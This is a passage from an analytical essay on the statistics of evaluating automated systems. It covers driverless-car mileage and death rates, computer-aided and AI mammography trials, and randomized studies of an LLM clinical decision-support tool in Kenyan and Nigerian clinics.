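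The harm may well be smaller than it looks, or not real, but a hospital like those two would have little reason to risk it for an alert with no demonstrated overall benefit. The ethics boards had let the researchers enroll patients without consent because an informational alert seemed to carry minimal risk. The committee monitoring safety during the trial reviewed the six hospitals' results together, so it could have missed a rise in deaths at two small hospitals.

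The researchers could see the difference between teaching and non-teaching hospitals because they randomized patients within each hospital, which gave every hospital its own control group. But the trial couldn't show what caused the difference, because hospitals weren't randomly assigned to be teaching or non-teaching. The two smaller hospitals may have had fewer pharmacists at night, different patients, or some other feature associated with having no trainees. Researchers could test whether the harm is real by running a new trial in other non-teaching hospitals and specifying the comparison in advance.

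### Contamination and clustering

Randomizing patients can lead to *contamination* when the same clinician treats patients in both groups. A doctor who has seen a dozen kidney alerts may start checking for kidney injury in patients without an alert. This makes the groups more alike, so the system's measured benefit or harm can be smaller than its real effect.

Wilson and colleagues expected some contamination and enrolled 20% more patients to allow for it. They acknowledged that a larger trial can detect a smaller effect but can't remove the bias. The number of patients a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so 20% more patients make up for only about a 9% loss of effect ($1/\sqrt{1.2} \approx 0.91$). If a quarter of the benefit had spread to the control group, the trial would have needed about 78% more patients. The estimated effect did not shrink as clinicians gained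 experience with the alerts, which suggests that contamination was not a serious problem.

A trial can instead randomize clinicians, wards or whole hospitals, so that everyone in a group works the same way. In the kidney trial, randomizing clinicians would have been impractical because alerts for a typical patient reached seven clinicians. Randomizing whole hospitals would have avoided contamination but required many more hospitals.

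The reason is *clustering*. Patients of the same doctor or hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient from the same group adds less information than one from a new group. If each group has $m$ patients, and a share $\rho$ of the variation in outcomes is between groups, the number of patients is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent patients:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

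A trial with 6,000 patients in 60 wards of 100 and a $\rho$ of 0.02 provides as much information as one with about 2,000 independent patients. With the same number of patients in six hospitals of 1,000, it provides as much as one with fewer than 300. If researchers randomize wards but analyze the patients as if they were independent, their confidence interval will be much too narrow, and they may mistake a difference between wards for an effect of the software.

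A hospital group that has decided to install a system everywhere can still randomize the order in which its sites get it. Researchers call this a *stepped-wedge* trial, and the British kidney alert study used one. At any moment, the sites still waiting serve as controls, so a change in national practice or a bad flu season affects both groups. If every site makes the same mistakes when introducing the software, the design can't separate the effect of those mistakes from the effect of the software itself, but it can show whether the harm fades if researchers follow the early sites long enough.

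Carmakers could do something similar with software updates, such as the one that added Autosteer to many Teslas. If a company chose at random which cars got a new feature first and recorded every car's complete mileage, the cars still waiting would be a fair control group, with the same kinds of owners and equipment. Drivers could still decide when to use the feature, so the comparison would measure the effect of offering it.

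No single design deals with every threat, and most evaluations need to combine several of them:

| Threat | Design that deals with it |
|---|---|
| People use the system on safer roads or for easier cases | Compare like with like on each type of road or case, or offer the system to people at random and count all their driving or cases |
| Buyers of the system differ from other drivers | Check roads or crashes that the system should not affect, or randomize who gets it first |
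| The system comes with other useful equipment | Compare it with cars that have the same equipment except for the system |
| Something else changes everywhere at the same time | Control sites over the same months |
| The site makes other changes on the same day | Introduce the changes on different dates, in random order across sites |
| Outcomes were already improving or getting worse | Monthly figures for several years before the change |
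| Staff are still learning the system | Monthly figures for a year or more after the change |
| Clinicians apply what they learn to patients in the control group | Randomize clinicians, wards or hospitals instead of patients |
| Patients of the same clinician or hospital have similar outcomes | Many groups, and an analysis that allows for clustering |
| The system helps at some sites and harms at others | Randomize within each site, and choose the comparisons between sites in advance |

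## How much data is needed and how long it takes

Even with a well-designed comparison, researchers have to wait for enough events. Injury crashes are common enough that they can get an answer from a large robotaxi fleet within months. Deaths are so rare that getting an answer can take decades, and by then the company will have replaced the software many times.

### What a record without deaths can show

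Suppose a system causes some kind of harm at a rate of $r$ per unit of exposure, such as a mile or a patient. The probability that it causes none in $n$ units is $(1-r)^n$, which is close to $e^{-rn}$ when $r$ is small. An evaluator who has seen no harm wants to know how high the true rate could still be. The usual limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

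$$e^{-rn} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad r = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 600 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the true rate is probably below 3 in 600, or 1 in 200. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The rate could still be 1 in 300, which would mean about 3,300 reactions if a million people took the drug.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. In 2013, US crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

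One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. The test also fails many fleets that are safer than human drivers. A fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and would have only a 22% chance of having none.

ISO 21448, an international standard for the safety of assisted and automated driving, uses the same formula to set test distances. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that if the car shows severe enough hazardous behavior before completing the distance, the developer must modify the system and start a new test. This is sensible engineering, but if the modifications don't help, repeated testing makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test, so after 14 attempts it will more likely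 than not have passed at least once. An evaluator should ask how many tests came before the successful one.

### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers will still kill people, so its developer has to show that it kills fewer. But counts of rare events vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the expected number. Over a billion miles, the expected number of deaths is 10.9 at the human rate and 8.7 for the safer fleet, and chance could easily move either count by three, which is more than the difference between them.

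The gap grows in proportion to the miles, while the chance variation grows only with their square root, so a large enough distance will separate the two. If $H$ is the human rate and $A$ the fleet's improvement, the distance is

$$n = \frac{(1-A)(1.645 + 0.842)^2}{A^2 H}$$

The 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the chance of declaring an equally dangerous fleet safer, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a 20% improvement in deaths, Kalra and Paddock get about 11 billion miles, or 518 years for their hundred cars. Because $A$ is squared, smaller improvements take far more driving to prove, and a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles.

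More frequent outcomes need much less driving:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock warn that even these distances are too short, because they were calculated as if the human rate were known and fixed. Police records miss many injuries and crashes, and human driving also gets safer over time. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better cars. A developer that needs 20 years to prove a 20% improvement may by then be comparing its cars with an outdated human rate.

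A developer can shorten the wait by using a *non-inferiority* test, which requires showing only that the new system isn't worse by more than a set margin. If a fleet is really 20% safer than human drivers, showing that it is no more than 20% more dangerous takes about 2.8 billion miles, instead of the 11 billion needed to show that it is safer, because the gap to be detected is twice as wide. But a fleet that passes the test could still kill more people than human drivers do.

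### What today's driverless mileage says about deaths

Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's simplest test. It hasn't passed that test, because its cars have been in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a Tesla going about 95 miles per hour hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and one person died, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*. The Waymo could hardly have prevented the crash, but a fair count has to include it because the human baseline also includes blameless drivers who get hit.

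If that were the only death, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the national rate of 1.09. Any other death would push the limit higher. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways and motorcycles and counts people killed, not vehicles involved.

How much longer this takes depends on how much safer the cars are than human drivers. If Waymo's true death rate is 80% below the national rate, about 578 million miles would give it a better than 80% chance of showing a rate below the human one. The fleet had driven 220.6 million miles through March 2026. At its recent pace of about 51 million miles every three months, it will reach 578 million around the end of 2027. If the true rate is only 20% lower, the fleet needs 11 billion miles, which would take about 55 years at the same pace, or a little over five years if the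 pace doubled every year.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove safety by test-driving before release. That is still true for deaths. But a commercial fleet of several thousand cars can drive far more miles than a hundred test cars, and a large benefit can be detected much sooner than a small one. Waymo points out that once the human comparison data exceed about 100 million miles, as they now do, adding more barely narrows the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of crashes in its own fleet.

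Developers have evidence of safety besides mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem objects that anyone who builds a car already has reasons to think it safe, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how many death-free miles a developer needs given its confidence beforehand, and how many more it needs after a death.

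In a simplified example, a car has either half the human death rate or twice that rate, and engineers are 90% sure it has the lower rate. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be 98% sure. If there were one death in those miles, they should be 92% sure. A skeptic who started at 50% would reach only 84% after the same deathless record. The post acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence afterward depends heavily on confidence before. Prior evidence can shorten the wait considerably, but only for people who trust it, and the company usually produced it.

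### Computer-aided mammography: approved first, measured later

Medicine has a longer record of systems spreading before anyone has enough data. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. The radiologist read the image, then looked at the software's marks before making the final decision. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for the software in 2002, and most clinics adopted it.

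Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities began using the software during that time:

| At the seven facilities | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers the screening caught) | 80.4% | 84.0% |
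| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The changes in the first and last rows were small enough to be due to chance. The fall in specificity was too large for that, and biopsies rose by about 20%. For every 1,000 healthy women, about 30 more had a false alarm. If the tiny rise in cancers found was real, there were roughly 600 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

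Only seven facilities in the study had adopted the software, their radiologists were new to it, and they were reading film, which digital images soon replaced. A supporter could still reasonably say that the study had measured beginners using an obsolete version.

Lehman and colleagues answered that objection in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015). They compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with computer-aided detection to 129,807 read without it, from 2003 to 2009, by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it. Specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way.

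Radiologists who had the software might have differed from those who didn't, so Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 who had read mammograms with and without it. Their odds of catching a cancer were 47% lower with the software (interval 3% to 71%). A radiologist who expects the software to mark anything important may look less carefully at the rest of the image, as the aided students did in the flight and prescribing experiments. The interval is too wide to say how large the loss was, but it makes an undetected benefit unlikely.

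By then the software was costing the United States more than $400 million a year. The *evaluation lag*, the time between a system's first wide use and a reliable estimate of its net effect, was about 13 years if wide use began when Medicare started paying for the software. The lag for antilock brakes was even longer. A few hundred thousand mammograms were enough to estimate the software's effect, and American clinics produce tens of millions a year, so rarity didn't cause the delay. Nobody had to collect the results as a condition of approval or payment.

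### The Swedish trial of AI screening

Sweden's MASAI trial tested a newer kind of mammography software before it became routine. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without it. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, the AI software marked suspicious areas and estimated each woman's risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read her images.

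In 2023 the researchers reported that the AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44% without an increase in false alarms. Workload is quick to measure because it doesn't depend on what happens to the women afterward.

The main outcome, interval cancers, took longer to measure. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening, before the next one is due or within two years of the last scheduled one. These cancers tend to be aggressive, and some are tumors that the radiologists overlooked. To count them, the researchers had to follow the last women to join until the end of 2024. In January 2026, almost five years after the first woman joined, Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues published the result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

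| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

(The numbers of cancers follow from the published rates and sensitivities.)

The trial was a non-inferiority test. The researchers decided in advance that the AI would pass if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI narrowly passed. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so they don't establish the 12% reduction that Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) announced. The ASCO Post's *Interval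 Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

The improvement in sensitivity is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer were found between screenings. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, the control group should have had about as many tumors, so about 65 of its tumors had not been found within two years. Some of these will be found at a later screening, delaying those women's treatment. Others may grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding either kind raises sensitivity, even though finding the second kind leads to treatment that nobody needed.

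Later screening rounds could help show whether the extra cancers the AI found were caught early or were harmless. If the AI found tumors early, later rounds should find fewer cancers in the women it screened. If the total number of cancers found stays higher year after year, many of the extra ones were probably harmless.

Nobody yet knows whether the AI changes how many women die of breast cancer, and a trial the size of MASAI may never show it. Suppose 4 women in 1,000 die of breast cancer within ten years, and AI screening cuts that by a tenth. Researchers would need about 370,000 women in each group, seven times as many as in each MASAI group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that the trial tested only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, in one country, with moderately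 to highly experienced radiologists.

For a health service short of radiologists, the evidence is still good enough to start using this system in similar clinics. The system saves a lot of work, and the trial makes a large increase in missed cancers unlikely. This evidence is much stronger than what American clinics had for the older software, even after years of use.

### When the version changes before the answer arrives

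A clinic that buys screening AI in 2026 will probably get a later version than the one Swedish radiologists used in 2021. Driverless cars change even faster. *Certified Control* (2021) takes the strict view that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from the miles already driven. On that view, a company that updates its software every few months will never have enough miles to draw any conclusions about deaths.

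The problem is less severe for more common outcomes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 crash reports for three versions of Waymo's software, from June 2025 to April 2026, over roughly 116 million miles in four cities. If each version drove a third of the miles, Waymo's human baseline would predict about 146 injury crashes per version, so a reduction of about 80% would be obvious. It would also predict about eight serious-injury crashes per version, so a version with none would be clearly better than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would cause 0.4 deaths over one version's share of the miles, so even a version that caused none would be replaced before there was enough data to show that it caused fewer deaths than human drivers.

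Waymo pools the miles driven by all versions of its software in its published results. It argues that splitting the miles by version would reduce statistical power, that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet is growing, and that studies of emergency braking also pool different manufacturers' systems. Pooling is reasonable if the question is whether the fleet has reduced injuries so far, but a city can't use the pooled results to judge whether last month's update made the cars worse. Waymo says it has a separate internal process for approving each release, but under that process it approved the August 2025 update that led cars to pass stopped school buses.

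An average over all of a fleet's miles can hide a bad update for a long time. If a new version doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes, the fleet's overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.71 per million miles after 15 million miles on the new version. An analyst who looked at those 15 million miles separately would expect 20 injury crashes instead of 10, and would have about an 84% chance of detecting the change. Waymo's fleet drives that far in about four weeks. Detecting a doubled death rate in the same way could take more than 20 years if the original rate was a fifth of the national one.

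Outsiders can do a crude version of this check. Subtracting Waymo's totals through March 2026 from those through June leaves about 27 injury crashes in 51 million miles, or 0.5 per million, compared with 0.7 per million through March. The change could be due to chance, and Waymo may have revised some earlier cases, but there is no sign that the newer software was worse. Anyone could do the calculation properly if Waymo published its miles for each software version.

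### Getting a usable answer sooner

A study can finish sooner by measuring an earlier, more common outcome in place of a rare one. Waymo's results for serious injuries make it likely that its cars also reduce deaths, since serious injuries and deaths often come from the same kinds of crash. Counting crashes would have been misleading for antilock brakes, which reduced crashes without measurably reducing deaths. An early outcome is a good substitute if it captures every important way the system could affect the later one. In cancer screening, interval cancers come closer to meeting this condition than workload does, but counting them reveals little about overtreatment.

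Simulation can provide evidence about deaths without waiting for them to happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. In the simulations, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. If the simulations are realistic, they can show that the software prevents crashes caused by human error, but they can't reveal errors the software would add, because the sample included only crashes that human drivers had caused.

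Monitoring each update as it goes out would catch some of the new errors but also raise false alarms. If an analyst checks every week and raises an alarm whenever chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time, a stable system will set off two or three alarms a year. A limit of 1 in 1,000 reduces that to about one in 19 years, but real problems then take longer to detect. The better choice depends on how disruptive it is to pause an update. A company that can reverse a software release overnight can tolerate a few false alarms.

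Companies and regulators also need a rule for how much old evidence counts after a change. Discarding all of it after a minor change wastes good data, but keeping all of it assumes that nothing important changed. In the mailing-list post, the researcher says he and his colleagues have worked on refining the reasoning to handle a change in the car or its use. A simple approach is to give earlier miles less weight, perhaps half after a modest change and zero after a switch to a new driving model. The weight should also fall if an unchanged car moves to a snowy city. These weights are guesses, so the company should choose them before it sees the new results and report how low they could go before the conclusion changed.

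Kalra and Paddock recommended planning for this from the start. They proposed pilot programs in which companies, insurers, government and consumers share liability, along with scheduled safety reviews and rules that change as evidence comes in. Similarly, a company can release the system in stages, starting in a few places and expanding only if the results there are good enough. This works best if the company picks the first sites at random and publishes the conditions for expansion beforehand. Otherwise it may start on the easiest streets and mistake good results there for proof that the system is safe on harder ones.

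### The cost of waiting and the cost of being wrong

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, also at RAND, tried to estimate how many lives are lost by waiting for safer automated cars. They modeled US road deaths under a policy that allows automated cars to be sold once they are 10% safer than the average driver, and compared it with policies that wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

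RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios for releasing self-driving cars. In the first, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, they go on sale in 2040, when they are already nearly perfect, and save 580,000 lives by 2070. Across 500 possible futures, earlier release saved more lives in the short run in most futures and in the long run in all of them.

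Much of the difference comes from the model's assumption that cars improve faster when more people use them, so delaying the mediocre car also delays the nearly perfect one. If developers could have reached 90% by 2035 with test fleets and simulation, the strict policy would have delayed sales by 15 years instead of 20, and the difference would be smaller. Use does not always bring improvement. Radiologists used the older mammography software for more than a decade, and Lehman and colleagues still found no benefit.

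A harder problem is that nobody can tell when a car is 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing a 10% reduction in deaths takes about 51 billion miles. A policy of releasing cars at that point would in practice mean releasing cars that someone believes are 10% safer, and some of those would turn out to be more dangerous than human drivers. RAND's article concedes that there was no accepted method for telling when a car had reached a given level of safety. Kalra herself thought the right answer was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, partly because a backlash after one bad crash could stop the whole industry. (Her husband was president of a self-driving company at the time, which RAND disclosed, saying he had no influence on the work.)

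The harm done by releasing a dangerous car depends heavily on how widely it is used. Suppose a car is 10% more dangerous than human drivers, and it takes two years to discover this and withdraw it. If the car drove 1% of the country's 3.2 trillion miles a year, it would cause about 70 extra deaths. If it drove half, it would cause about 3,500. Delay can do as much harm, because holding back a car that is 10% safer for two years would fail to prevent the same number of deaths over the same mileage.

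In RAND's first scenario, automated cars take 40 years to account for 80% of all miles driven, so limiting them for the first few years would prevent little automated driving. That makes a small, closely watched release better than either a ban or unrestricted sales, provided there is some reason to expect a benefit and the regulator can withdraw the system. The argument is weaker for a system that could reach everyone at once, because a limit would delay more of the benefit, while having no limit would expose everyone if the system turned out to be harmful.

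American mammography failed to withdraw the software because, by the time the evidence was solid, clinics had bought it, radiologists were used to it, and Medicare was paying for each use. In the first years, Medicare could have paid only clinics that reported their results, and had some of them start later, in random order. Fenton and colleagues needed fewer than half a million mammograms, so such a program could have produced its first answer before most clinics bought the software.

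## What has been measured for AI assistants

An AI assistant that advises a clinician or writes code for a programmer leaves a person in charge, much as driver assistance does. Studies of these assistants mostly use process measures, such as mistakes in patients' notes or the number of code changes a programmer finishes. It is harder to measure whether patients end up healthier or whether the software harms its users less. Researchers have measured both mistakes in the notes and patients' health for one medical assistant, AI Consult, in the same Kenyan clinics.

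### Fewer errors in the notes

AI Consult is software belonging to Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and makes decisions without a doctor in the room. As the officer fills in the electronic record, the software sends each finished part to GPT-4o, an OpenAI large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots). The officer then sees green for no concerns, yellow for optional advice, or red for a warning that the officer must acknowledge but can then ignore.

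In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers in each of 15 clinics. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, reported the results. The study covered 39,849 visits, but the error rates come from a random sample of 5,666, whose notes 108 physicians read without knowing which officers had the tool. In the first month, the tool made little difference to treatment errors. Penda then began coaching officers to act on red warnings, and from March 1 the differences were clear. (The error rates in this table follow from the published reductions.)

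| Visits with an error in | Without the tool | With the tool | Reduction (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. For treatment errors, their agreement was only 22% of the way from chance to perfect. Random disagreement among reviewers who don't know which group a visit belongs to tends to hide a real difference between the groups rather than create a false one.

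More seriously, the physicians saw only the notes, and the tool changed how officers wrote them. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. An officer who asked about allergies but didn't write down the answer would appear not to have asked. Some of the fall in history errors, the largest in the table, may therefore come from fuller notes. When Korom and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate the notes, the measured fall in treatment errors was 22% instead of 13%. They suggest that officers who had a language model checking their notes may have learned to write notes that a language model rates highly.

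Penda also phones patients eight days after a visit, but only about 39% answered. Among those who did, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' behavior can also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those whose officer had prescribed an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate drugs (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the drug.

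### A trial that followed the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. Callers who didn't know the group assignments phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which cases were treatment failures. A failure could be a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned trip to a hospital, a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or a death.

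Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failure was rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of failure rates.

The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups attended different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of the others. The Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. The trial randomized officers, not patients, and with about six officers per clinic, chance can easily put most of one clinic's patients in the same group. If treatment fails more often at the clinics that supplied more of the tool group, the tool gets blamed for it. A hypothetical pair of clinics shows how:

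| Treatment failures | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 16 of 400 (4%) | 33 of 1,100 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 11 of 1,100 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 27 of 1,500 (1.8%) | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the failure rate for all clinics combined is a third higher with the tool, an example of Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for officers may also have contributed, since it keeps one busy officer with many failures from dominating the result.

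The adjusted figure is the better guide because it compares patients within the same clinic. The estimates for 14 of the trial's 16 clinics favored the tool. This is weaker support than it sounds because the statistical model pulled each clinic's estimate toward the average, and a typical clinic had only about 12 failures.

Agweyu and colleagues' adjusted estimate is 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be about 2,000 fewer failures, with a range from 5,200 fewer to 400 more. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures and correctly added that it was not statistically significant. The story did not mention that the unadjusted count of failures was higher in the tool group.

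The trial was too small to show whether the tool reduces failures. It was designed to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. By a standard calculation with the same assumptions, detecting a 23% reduction would take roughly 40,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people. He was probably referring to hospitalizations and deaths, for which the trial's report gives a figure of more than 100,000. Fourteen patients in the tool group and 17 in the other group were hospitalized or died, which is far too few to show a difference.

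### Why better notes need not mean healthier patients

The physician panel rated 2,000 notes from the trial, and the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool. The trial therefore found a clear improvement in the notes, a process measure, but no clear change in patients' health. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* put the improvement in its headline, although the trial was designed to measure treatment failure.

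These results are compatible. In the 2025 study, physicians found a treatment error in about half of all visits, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure within two weeks. Most of the errors must therefore have done no harm that a two-week follow-up could detect. Many patients had infections that would have cleared up whatever the officer prescribed.

If failures fell in proportion to treatment errors, a 13% reduction in errors would take failures from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17. A trial designed to detect a fall from 20 to 10 would probably miss that, so the trial could have produced much the same result even if the 2025 results are correct. The tool could reduce failures by more than 13% if red warnings catch the most dangerous errors, or by less if it mainly tidies up notes.

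Two weeks is also too short to observe some benefits. If an officer treats high blood pressure that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, the patient may avoid a stroke ten years later. But the trial found no sign that officers diagnosed high blood pressure more often with the tool (4.7% of eligible adults, compared with 5.5% without it), so there is little reason to assume a large unmeasured benefit of this kind.

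It is still reasonable for Penda to keep using the tool. It costs about four cents per patient, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, and a large increase in treatment failures is unlikely. But the evidence does not give a health ministry reason to expect that the tool would make patients noticeably healthier.

### The errors AI Consult adds

The trial's physician panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red warning. They judged the advice somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 31 cases and clearly so in 11, a total of 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully or partly in 77% of cases, but the panel thought they were justified in how far they followed it in only 28%. Since the panel considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, many of the unjustified decisions were probably failures to act on good advice. If officers often misjudge good advice, it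 is doubtful that they would reliably catch bad advice.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a net count, for an earlier version of AI Consult. Physicians reviewed 1,469 patient records from July to September 2024. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 cases (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the officer's final notes. The reviewers also counted 118 cases in which a risk in the officer's first notes was fully removed.

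Subtracting 67 from 118 leaves a gain of 51 cases, or about 3.5 per 100 patients, but this treats every case as equally serious. If the average harm added was more than about 1.8 times as bad as the average harm removed, the tool made things worse overall. The 118 may also be too high. According to the same safety review, the risk was fully removed in 12.1% of the notes that officers changed, or about 67 notes. If officers left the other 51 notes unchanged, the good advice may never have reached those patients. In that case, the tool would have removed harm in as many cases as it added harm.

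Penda's own audit of the 2024 version had found no unsafe advice in 100 cases. If 7.8% of the advice was harmful, the probability of finding none in 100 random cases is about 3 in 10,000, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The model or the way officers used it may have changed between the two reviews, but it is at least as likely that the reviewers defined harm differently.

Reviews of red warnings can't find errors that the tool failed to flag. In the 2025 study, physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the final treatment check was green. People with an automated aid tend to miss what the aid misses, as experiments by Skitka and by Lyell and colleagues found. Penda could measure this effect directly because, for officers without the tool, the software ran in the background and recorded the color it would have shown. If officers who saw green made more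 errors than officers without the tool whose visits would have been marked green, false reassurance would be a likely cause.

The trial found one possible new error that nobody had been looking for. Officers with the tool classified 50% of eligible patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% without it (odds ratio 0.88, interval 0.78 to 0.98). At the higher rate, about 135 more patients in the tool group would have been classified as at risk. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool recognized some of these patients as already having diabetes, which would make the lower rate an improvement. That is possible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they list almost the same number of patients as diagnosed with diabetes in each group (32 and 33).

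Chance is another explanation, because the trial made about a dozen secondary comparisons without correcting for their number. If the tool had no effect on any of them, at least one would still look statistically significant nearly half the time. The practical harm was small either way, since officers tested only about 5% of the patients they considered at risk. A follow-up study should check whether warnings about a patient's current illness draw attention away from diseases that develop slowly.

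### Physicians who saw the same patients

The Kenyan studies do not show how much of the improvement in the notes reflects better decisions. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two Nigerian clinics. Each of 660 patients first saw a community health worker, who wrote a plan for tests and treatment, received a language model's comments on it, and wrote a revised plan. The patient then saw a physician, who started afresh and provided the actual treatment. The physician later rated both of the health worker's plans without being told which was which.

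Researchers also offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia, so the study could compare the plans with what was wrong with the patient as well as with another person's opinion. Each patient had one plan made with the model's help and one made without it, so differences between patients or clinics can't explain the results.

The health workers said the model's comments helped them provide better care for 95% of patients, and they changed their prescriptions for 54%. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw almost no improvement. They found some error in 64% of the original plans, and the revised plans were better by only 0.9 percentage points. The standard error implies an interval from about 4 points better to 2 points worse. Missing medications became slightly less common, while tests that the physicians considered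 useless became slightly more common.

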